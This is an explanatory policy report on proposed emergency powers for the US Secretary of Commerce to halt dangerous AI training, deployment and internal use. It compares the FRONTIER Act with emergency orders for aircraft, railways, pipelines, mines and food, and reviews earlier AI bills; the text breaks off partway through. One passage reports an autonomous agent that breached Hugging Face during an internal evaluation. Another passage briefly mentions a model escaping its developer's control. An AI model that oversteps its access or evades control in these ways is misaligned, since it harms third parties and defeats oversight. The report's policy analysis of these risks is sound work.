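# Emergency powers for the US Secretary of Commerce to halt dangerous AI activity

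## What a halt order is and how one is reviewed

A halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict an activity. For AI, it would require a company to fully or partly stop training a model, offering it to customers, or using it internally. The most complete American proposal would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, the cabinet member responsible for trade, industry and technical standards.

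Suppose a company runs a model that officials believe could soon cause mass harm, perhaps because tests suggest it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company interprets the same tests differently and keeps the model running. A law on halt orders has to specify who can order the company to stop, how much that official must prove, whether the proof must come before the order or can come after, and who can lift the order if the official turns out to be wrong. If officials wait until they are certain, the harm may happen before they act, but if they act on a guess, they can take away a product that other businesses depend on.

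### Where the law stands in December 2026

It is fairly safe to infer that no federal statute in force explicitly gives the Secretary this power. In mid-November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring described an emergency authority that a pending bill "would" give the Secretary, which suggests he did not already have it (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The only real episode also supports this inference. When the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export controls, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The department rescinded the controls at the end of that month but reserved the right to reconsider.

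Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the pending bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It concerns "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and "frontier developers", the companies that have trained such a model or begun to. Section 8 would let the Secretary act against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is roughly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Another bill introduced the same day, H.R. 9917, would give a shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, though Policy Gradients, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's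 Best*, calls Section 8 a "unique provision".

Neither bill is close to becoming law. As of early September, the House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees and taken no further step (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by 18 November. On 19 November, Trahan issued a summary of a rewritten version and promised the full text soon (press release, carried by Targeted News Service). The text had still not appeared a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes (summarised in Lau, Frame and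 colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The July text remains the only bill text, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After that, a sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### What there is to stop

A model passes through several stages, and an order to stop means something different at each.

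To train a model, a developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, on thousands of chips for weeks or months until the model performs well. Training can continue after the original run through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts this later work towards the computing threshold too. To halt training, engineers end the computing jobs. Developers save copies of the weights as they go, so a halted run can usually resume from the last copy, and the company loses time and the cost of idle chips. The saved weights do nothing until somebody runs them, but a thief could still take them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk accordingly covers a developer's "storage" of a model. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists only development, deployment and internal use as activities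 the Secretary could suspend or restrict. It is unclear from that list whether an order could also dictate how a company guards a halted model.

Testing comes next, and it overlaps with training. Staff or outside evaluators check what the model can do, partly by trying to make it do harmful things. Tests can themselves go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast, which cites earlier reporting. An order that exempted testing would not have covered this incident. But a company banned from all testing could never show that it had fixed a fault, so a workable order would probably allow some tests under tight conditions, for instance on machines with no internet connection.

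Once a model works well enough, the developer's own staff start using it to write software or do research on the next model. This internal use can begin long before the model is released and can continue even if it never is. An order to halt internal use requires the company to cut off its staff's access. Customers don't lose a service, so the order is less disruptive for people outside the company, but outsiders can't easily see whether the company has obeyed.

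Deployment, or release to customers, is the stage that the public sees. Under the House bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties, unless it gives them access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The weights normally stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests to those servers. Halting deployment is then technically simple, because the servers only have to stop answering. But a halt hurts anyone who has built something on the model. The June order took Anthropic's two models offline for 18 days, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, went to federal court over it.

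Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on private machines. An order to the developer can stop further downloads from its own site, but it does not affect copies people already have. For openly released models, the order therefore has to come before release, when officials have only test results and no record of how the model behaves in public use.

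### Licences, recalls, injunctions and pauses

Governments have other ways of stopping things, and debates about AI often run them together.

A halt power lets a company act until the government objects, whereas a licensing system makes it wait for approval. Official delay therefore holds up the company under licensing, but under a halt power it leaves the public exposed if the danger is real. The United States has no general licence for AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, but it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as Mondaq explains in *AI* (2026). An official who can halt AI activity but not license it therefore has to learn of the danger from sources other than licence applications. The FRONTIER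 Act would rely partly on incident reports and partly on private assessors, called independent verification organizations, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

A recall deals with goods that have already reached their buyers, as when a carmaker takes back or repairs cars with faulty brakes. The idea fits AI badly. If a model runs on the developer's servers, customers have no copy to return, and switching the model off withdraws it from all of them at once. If the weights have been published, the developer has no way to take back the copies that others hold.

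An injunction can have the same effect as a halt order, but a judge issues it. Government lawyers must first persuade a court that they have a legal claim against the company and that stopping the harm cannot wait. Federal judges can act very fast, even without hearing the other side, but they must normally extend an order issued that way or hold a hearing within 14 days. The bigger obstacle is finding a legal claim, because it is hard to name a general federal law that a company breaks merely by running a dangerous model. A halt power would supply that law. It would also let the official issue the order without going to court first, and the company would have to sue to have it lifted.

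A company that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time without penalty. In practice, though, a voluntary pause can be hard to distinguish from an order. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, as Lau and colleagues record in their roundup for that month. The administration imposed controls on Anthropic the same month, and a company in OpenAI's position might well have wondered what would happen if it refused.

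### The Commerce Department

Commerce mostly promotes business and collects statistics. Two of its offices matter here.

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. It decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country, and it can investigate and punish companies that ship without one. It also regulates some activity inside the country, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. But Congress gave the bureau these powers to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, not to stop an AI model running in the United States from endangering Americans.

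The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot order a company to do anything. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement laboratory, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

A halt order would require someone able to judge what a model can do and someone with the legal power to act on that judgment. The FRONTIER Act would add a third office, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive the incident reports, license the private assessors and consult with the Secretary on emergency orders. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes this workload at length.

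### Checking the decision

Most of the legal terms used in reviewing federal agency actions come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They are easier to learn from a simpler case than one involving a frontier model. Suppose a city health inspector closes a restaurant on a Friday evening because sewage is coming up through the kitchen floor. City and state law would govern that case, but the concepts are much the same.

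However bad the kitchen is, the inspector needs *statutory authority*, meaning a law that lets the health department close a kitchen for this kind of reason. When a company claims that a federal agency lacks authority, judges read the statute for themselves. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, they no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because the statute is ambiguous. An express halt power would matter so much because an official who stretches an older law to cover AI risks having a judge read it more narrowly.

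Next the inspector makes a *finding*, a written statement of the facts that satisfy the law. "Sewage on the kitchen floor at seven o'clock" is a finding, but "poor hygiene" is almost too vague to count as one. A court reviewing a federal agency's order considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, not better ones its lawyers think of later. The comparison with AI is weaker here, because anyone can see sewage, whereas a finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk would be a prediction. It would probably rely on tests whose meaning experts dispute, and the company would hold much of the evidence.

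*Notice* tells the owner of a business what is wrong, and a *hearing* gives the owner a chance to answer. If a restaurant has a cracked tile or a missing certificate, both come before any closure. If there is sewage in the kitchen, the inspector shuts it at once and hears the owner afterward. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem before a first, provisional order, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. After the order, the company could ask for an expedited hearing.

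The party with the *burden of proof* at the hearing loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the department has the burden and nobody can show where the water came from, the restaurant reopens. Under the bill, the Secretary would have the burden, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In an ordinary court challenge afterwards, the burden shifts to the company, which has to show that the order was unlawful.

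Courts will generally hear such a challenge only against *final agency action*. A signed order closing a business qualifies, unlike an inspector's remark that he is considering one, because the agency has finished deciding and the owner faces legal consequences. The Supreme Court set out these two conditions in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). A provisional halt order would meet the second condition, since it would bind the company immediately, but it might not meet the first, since it would rest on a determination that the Secretary calls preliminary.

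Under *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, the usual test for federal agencies, a judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave reasons connecting them to its decision. She does not repeat the agency's inspection. If a department closed a restaurant, for example, its order would fail if it had ignored a plumber's report or closed the dining room for a fault in the car park. A debatable order can survive even if the judge would have decided otherwise. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise. The Secretary's lawyers would surely cite that case, and the company's lawyers could answer that the science of testing AI models is young and that Commerce has far less experience of it than nuclear regulators had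 of reactors. Export controls largely escape this review because Congress exempted them from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act in 2018.

The restaurant loses money while the challenge goes on, so its owner can ask for a *stay*, which suspends the order in the meantime. A federal judge weighs whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. When an order is short, the ruling on the stay may be the only one that matters. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and few federal lawsuits reach judgment that quickly. Refusing a stay would in practice let the order run its course, while granting one would put the model back into service before anyone had settled whether it was dangerous.

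## Emergency orders in other dangerous industries

Congress already allows federal officials to ground aircraft, stop trains, shut down pipelines, evacuate mines and close food factories before the owner has had a hearing. The statutes differ considerably on how soon someone reviews the order and whether the reviewer works for the agency that issued it.

### What officials can order

Pilots and airlines need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the agency can stop them from operating by suspending it. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), the FAA must normally give its reasons and hear the holder's answer before it acts, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board suspends the order. In an emergency the FAA can skip the hearing, and an appeal doesn't suspend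 the order if the FAA's Administrator tells the Board that safety requires it to take effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board has five days to decide. If it finds none, the order is suspended while the rest of the appeal continues, with a decision due within 60 days of filing. Congress added the five-day review in 2000. The Board can decide this quickly because it considers only whether the order can wait, which is a much narrower question than whether the pilot or airline is unsafe.

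Section 46105(c) of the U.S. Code gives the FAA a blunter power. If the Administrator is "of the opinion" that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action, the FAA can issue orders with or without notice and without following the Administrative Procedure Act. It must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency, but Congress set no deadline for finishing it. The FAA used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. Of the orders described here, the grounding is probably the most similar to halting an AI model, because it applied to a whole design rather than to one careless operator.

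Railway orders need more of a factual basis. *Emergency authority*, section 20104 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Transportation to decide, through testing, inspection, investigation or research, that an unsafe condition or practice has caused an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm. The order must describe the condition and explain how the railway can get relief. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration's *EO 21 Notice 1* stopped trains on a line between Arcata and Napa Junction in California until the railway had repaired its track and crossing signals and trained its staff to maintain the track. Congress also guarded against inaction by letting a rail worker who faces imminent injury sue the Secretary for failing, without any reasonable basis, to issue an order.

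Under section 60117(p) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a pipeline condition is an "imminent hazard" if there is a substantial likelihood that it will cause death, serious injury or similar harm before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could foreseeably finish. A crack that may burst a pipe in four months is therefore an imminent hazard if the proceeding would take six. The Secretary of Transportation must consider how an emergency order would affect the economy and customers' supply, and must explain in writing why the department's milder powers are not enough. The order can go only as far as the hazard requires.

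Under section 817 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, a mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" decides on the spot which area is affected and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from it, except a few people such as those who have to fix the problem. The order lasts until an inspector decides that the danger has passed. The *mine safety and health deskbook* from MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, reproduces the definition of imminent danger, which is a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. Section 817 has a slower procedure for a hazard that is not yet imminent but that existing technology cannot remove. The Secretary of Labor must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out.

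Only the Commissioner of Food and Drugs, who heads the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can suspend a food factory's registration, and the factory cannot put its food on the market during a suspension. Section 350d of title 21 of the U.S. Code allows a suspension when there is a "reasonable probability" of serious harm to health or death, even if the harm is not imminent. The company gets an informal hearing within two business days. If the suspension continues, the company must submit a plan to correct the problem, and the FDA must review the plan within 14 days.

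| Industry | Trigger | Who orders | Who reviews first | Days to a decision | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certificates (49 U.S.C. 44709) | Emergency in which safety requires immediate effect | FAA Administrator | National Transportation Safety Board | 5 on the emergency, 60 on the appeal | No stated consequence |
| Other aviation orders (49 U.S.C. 46105) | Administrator's opinion that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action | FAA Administrator | The FAA | No deadline | No stated consequence |
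| Railways (49 U.S.C. 20104) | Unsafe condition causing an emergency with a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm | Secretary of Transportation | The same department | 30 from the date of the order | Order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the emergency continues |
| Pipelines (49 U.S.C. 60117) | Harm substantially likely before a formal proceeding could finish | Secretary of Transportation | The same department | 30 from the company's petition | Order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the hazard continues |
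| Mines (30 U.S.C. 817) | Imminent danger of death or serious physical harm | Inspector acting for the Secretary of Labor | Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission | No deadline; hearing "forthwith" | No stated consequence |
| Food factories (21 U.S.C. 350d) | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | Commissioner of Food and Drugs | The same agency | Hearing within 2 business days; no deadline for the decision | No stated consequence |

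Only two of the first reviewers are independent of the official who gave the order. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA and need not accept its findings of fact. In 2012 Congress also removed a requirement that the Board accept most of the FAA's interpretations of the rules. The mine commission is separate from the Department of Labor, whose inspectors close the mines.

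A pipeline company's petition, by contrast, goes to an Associate Administrator of the agency that issued the order, according to the law firm Bracewell's *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*. When the agency first wrote its rules for these orders, the Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016) reported that lawyers worried this official could refuse a formal hearing and decide the matter anyway. Under the rule as Chan Robles reproduces it, a railway first has a conference with the Railroad Administration's own lawyers, then has 15 days to request a hearing, which starts within 14 days. Most of the 30 days could therefore pass before anyone testifies.

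The 30-day limit gives the department a reason to hurry, since a railway or pipeline order can lapse if the review takes too long. But the Secretary alone can keep the order in force by stating in writing that the danger continues. A pipeline company can then go to a federal district court, which must expedite the case, but suing does not suspend the order. The agency's rules, according to FindLaw, require it to reassess an order that has lasted more than 365 days.

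Mine operators can get an independent review of an imminent-danger order, but they cannot reopen while they wait, because neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief from the order. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of Commission orders* repeats this bar for the courts of appeals.

### Why the hearing can come afterwards

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to states and cities. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has accepted exceptions for more than a century.

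In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were putrid and told the company to hand them over for destruction, but it refused. The company had a reasonable argument that the city could have held a hearing first, since the poultry was in cold storage and nobody was about to eat it. The Supreme Court sided with Chicago, holding that legislators could decide that bad food was dangerous enough to justify immediate seizure, and that the owner could sue afterwards. The inspectors' opinion would not bind the court in that lawsuit, and if the poultry turned out to be sound, whoever had destroyed it would have to pay.

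*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave judges a general test for how much process is due, and when. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he could get a full hearing only later. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
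- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and he would get back pay if he won at the later hearing.

Five years later, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court considered orders that shut down a business. A 1977 statute, separate from the mine law above, required Interior Department inspectors to stop surface mining that immediately endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. A district court had found the procedure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed because the statute defined the danger specifically enough to restrain inspectors and gave operators a quick response. Operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless the agency held a hearing at or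 near the mine. The Court did not think that inspectors' occasional errors made the procedure itself unlawful.

### The three factors in one mine closure

Utah Power & Light ran large diesel scoops through the haulage tunnels of its Cottonwood Mine. Tests showed that the drivers had serious blind spots, and the federal mine safety agency issued a withdrawal order under its power to act on imminent dangers, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*.

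The mine operator's private interest was the use of its equipment and tunnels. Losing that use can cost a lot of money, and section 817 provides no compensation for a mistaken order. But the coal can still be mined later, and an inspector can lift the order as soon as the operator has dealt with the danger. A court would probably give this interest moderate weight.

The risk of error is harder to assess. An inspector can measure a blind spot, so the agency was unlikely to be wrong about that. But the order also depended on a prediction that the blind spots could kill someone very soon, and the mine had adopted lighting, traffic and operating rules to prevent such deaths. A hearing beforehand would have let the company explain those rules. The second factor therefore helps the company more here than it would if the inspector had found an explosive concentration of methane, which a meter can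 confirm in seconds.

The government's interest was in keeping miners alive. The scoops could have kept running during a prior hearing, and if the inspector was right, someone might have died before it ended. I expect this factor would decide the case in most courts, so the closure could lawfully come before the hearing.

The order was still wrong, and the mine commission vacated it on 31 October 1991, reversing an administrative law judge. It held that an imminent danger must be impending and require immediate withdrawal, and that a hazard that might cause a serious accident at some future time does not qualify. The case has a 1990 docket number, so the company waited at least ten months for the decision. Any serious due-process complaint it had would be about this wait, because the law the Court upheld in *Hodel* had five-day and 30-day limits and the mine statute has neither.

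An order to halt an AI model could fail in the same way if officials were right about what the model did in a test but misjudged how close a disaster was.

### Ninety days at a time

A prompt hearing offers less protection against an official who keeps renewing an order. The Department of Energy has been renewing orders since May 2025 under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 law that lets it order power plants to run in an emergency. These orders compel an activity rather than stop one, but their time limit is similar to the FRONTIER Act's limit for final orders. The Secretary could also renew those final orders by making a new finding.

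The department can act under section 202(c) with or without notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the department can renew it as often as it considers necessary. For decades it used the power sparingly, for heatwaves, cold snaps, floods and hurricanes. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders from 1977 to 2024 and 61 in the last two years. Since May 2025, the department has issued more than 40 orders and extensions to delay the retirement of power plants, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). Seven plants have had to stay open.

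The best-known example is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the retirement. A week before the closure, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It has renewed the order six times. The seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. By then, successive 90-day orders will have kept the plant open for almost 21 months. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner has spent more than $300 million complying with the orders. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the orders have prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups say there is no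 evidence that the grid ever needed the plant to avoid an emergency.

Michigan and others first had to ask the department to reconsider. The department missed the deadline for answering, which counted as a refusal under the Federal Power Act and let them go to court. Delay by the agency puts the order at risk for railways and pipelines, but here it only delayed the challengers.

On 11 September 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled unanimously against the department (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). Judge Cornelia Pillard called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop". The court reasoned that an emergency requires an immediate response specifically from the federal government, so the department must first find that the state has not acted and will not act in time. The department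 had relied on the possibility of a summer shortfall, but the industry assessment it cited also found that the region had enough resources to meet peak demand. Its later argument, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, was even weaker because ordinary planning deals with such risks.

The judges did not require the disaster to be close. They said a deteriorating nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years could be an emergency now, if preventing the outage required immediate action and the state would not act. This resembles the pipeline definition, and it would help an official who wanted to stop an AI project early. But the official would still need evidence of how likely and how severe the harm was. In this case, the department had offered no specifics on either.

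The victory changed little at the plant. The court vacated only the first order, which had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the ruling. The department then asked the full court to rehear the case and, in mid-November, issued the seventh order. The ruling did not directly order the plant to close, as Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency' to justify keeping* explains, but CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* treats the department's response as defiance, which fairly describes the department's attitude to the court's reasoning. Several lawsuits over the other plants had been on hold until the panel ruled.

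A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the department's request (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Michigan and the environmental groups filed their opposition by 18 November (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). The case could still go to the Supreme Court, and the department can meanwhile renew the Campbell order again in February.

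## Early AI bills and existing statutes, 2023 to early June 2026

Before June 2026, Congress had passed no law for stopping dangerous AI activity comparable to its laws on unsafe mines and aircraft. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model had to rely on a statute written for another purpose. The most likely candidates were the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act. None clearly allowed an official to stop an American company from offering a model to Americans or using it internally.

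### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make private industry supply the military. According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), its main parts are Title I, which lets the president put some contracts ahead of all others, Title III, which funds new factories through loans and subsidies, and Title VII, which contains miscellaneous powers. Under Title VII, the president can demand reports from companies and inspect their records.

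President Biden relied on the reporting power in October 2023. Section 4.2 of his executive order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results. The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the figure the FRONTIER Act now uses. The requirement covered unreleased models, but a company that reported an alarming test result had met the order's requirements and could continue its work.

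Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, objected even to the reports. At a budget hearing in June 2024, he told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Defense Production Act was meant to secure munitions in wartime and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that AI, chips and drones now mattered to defense, even though they were not tanks and missiles. She also asked for more tools for the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which takes Obernolte's side.

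Mehra makes the legal case more fully. She argues that the president can demand only information that helps to carry out the Act, that the Act exists to keep essential goods available, and that AI was not in short supply. But she supports her argument with passages about fraud, discrimination and labelling from elsewhere in Biden's order, whereas section 4.2 dealt with models that might help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the reports were easier to defend than she suggests. She does think courts would probably accept a duty to disclose security flaws if the aim was to guard against foreign adversaries.

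No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but never finalized it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, had urged Congress to authorize it explicitly, according to a notice beside the group's *Model Legislation* (2024). That suggests some of the rule's supporters also wanted a firmer legal basis for it.

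Using the Act to stop a model would have been much harder to justify than using it to ask questions, because the Act is meant for getting things made. An official could perhaps have used Title I to put the government's own computing jobs ahead of a company's training run, but only if there was a real defense need for the chips, and the company could have resumed when the government finished.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

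This 1977 law lets a president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The declaration lasts a year, and the president can renew it. Congress can end it early by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

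The Secretary of Commerce already has some power to halt dangerous AI activity. In 2019 Trump authorized the Secretary to prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or influence of foreign adversaries. Commerce used that authority in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to American customers. A similar order could probably keep a Chinese AI model off the American market.

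The law is harder to apply to an American company offering its own model to Americans. Government lawyers might argue that foreign hackers could steal or misuse the model, or that foreign investors own part of the company. The first argument identifies a foreign threat, but the law also requires a foreign interest in the property, and a small shareholding would be a weak basis for shutting down a whole product. The case is weaker still for internal use, where the company may not be dealing with anyone abroad. The threat does not even come from outside the country if the danger is that the model will escape its developer's control.

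The law also exempts "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a company whose model produces text and computer code would surely cite those rulings. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in February 2026, holding that it does not let the president impose tariffs.

### The Export Control Reform Act

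Commerce can use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without a declared emergency. It can refuse a licence for a shipment abroad or for a release to a foreign national inside the United States, known as a deemed export. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models on its control list for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

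Export law does not cover a purely domestic sale to Americans. It is less clear whether it covers sales to foreign customers, because they normally send questions to a server in the United States and never receive the model. Under Commerce's older guidance on cloud computing, letting someone use software remotely was not in itself an export of the software. But if the department did treat access as an export, a company that could not tell foreign users from American ones might have to switch the model off for everyone. Export law could therefore stop a domestic release indirectly, and Commerce relied on it against Anthropic in June 2026.

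The law could also disrupt internal use, because AI companies employ many foreign engineers and letting one of them work with controlled weights can be a deemed export. Citizens and permanent residents could keep using the model, however, so a licence requirement would not necessarily stop the work. Export controls are probably least useful for open releases, which cannot be reversed, because the controls generally do not cover technology and software that the developer has published.

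### A model bill with sweeping emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy published a draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024. It would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and required separate permits for the hardware, training, weights and deployment of the riskier models. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would have been a crime, so the law would have applied to work inside a company as well as to releases. *RTFB*, a post by the blogger Zvi, goes through the draft section by section.

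It also had an automatic stop for models in a middle category of risk, which would not have required an official to find that a model was dangerous. Developers would have had to test these models every month during training, and to report and stop training if a model scored 80% on any specified benchmark. They would then have needed permits to continue.

The emergency powers went much further. The president could declare an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, stop particular projects and take any other action within the scheme that the agency thought necessary against an "imminent major security risk". The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile article, quotes some of the specific powers, including seizing model weights,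 barring named people from going near AI hardware, and imposing "a general moratorium on the use or development of frontier AI".

The agency's head, the Administrator, could act before the president did. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. The Center's director called the six-month figure inflated and replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval (Green-Lowe, 2024, *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). They could both be describing the same provision, if an order could run for six months but needed the president's approval to continue past the second.

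A company that was denied a permit could appeal to a board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to a court. Zvi describes no separate, faster review for a company under an emergency order. Ignoring such an order would have been a felony, and felonies under the draft carried 10 to 25 years in prison.

Chilson called the powers dictatorial. Zvi also dislikes states of emergency, but he asks what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent and extreme threat, since Congress would take too long to pass a law. That is a good argument for some kind of halt power, but not for a moratorium on every frontier developer when only one company's model is dangerous. The pipeline statute limits an emergency order to what the hazard requires, and a similar limit would have addressed much of the criticism.

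### The Senate's 2024 bill

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. One of its findings cites testimony that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, with the power to prohibit a model's release.

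A developer that wanted to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would first run a government-designed evaluation to test whether the model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks compared with what a person could do without it. The developer would submit the results, and the Under Secretary could then open a review lasting up to 90 days. If the review found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of those kinds to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit its deployment, even if the danger was not imminent, and would have to explain why.

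The prohibition had no expiry date. The developer could submit new material and get another review within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days to decide. A developer that lost both the first review and the appeal could wait six months for the department's final answer, not counting the time between stages. The bill provided no special route to court, although the Administrative Procedure Act would normally have let the developer sue. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could lead to ten years in prison, and breaches of the law carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

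This was closer to licensing than to an emergency power, and it had two large gaps. It defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so the Under Secretary could not have stopped a company from using a dangerous model itself. The review also began with a notice from a developer seeking to release a model, and the bill offered no clear way to reopen the question if a danger came to light after release. The bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish, although Commerce could have tried to require this by regulation. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

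### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy, rather than Commerce, to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

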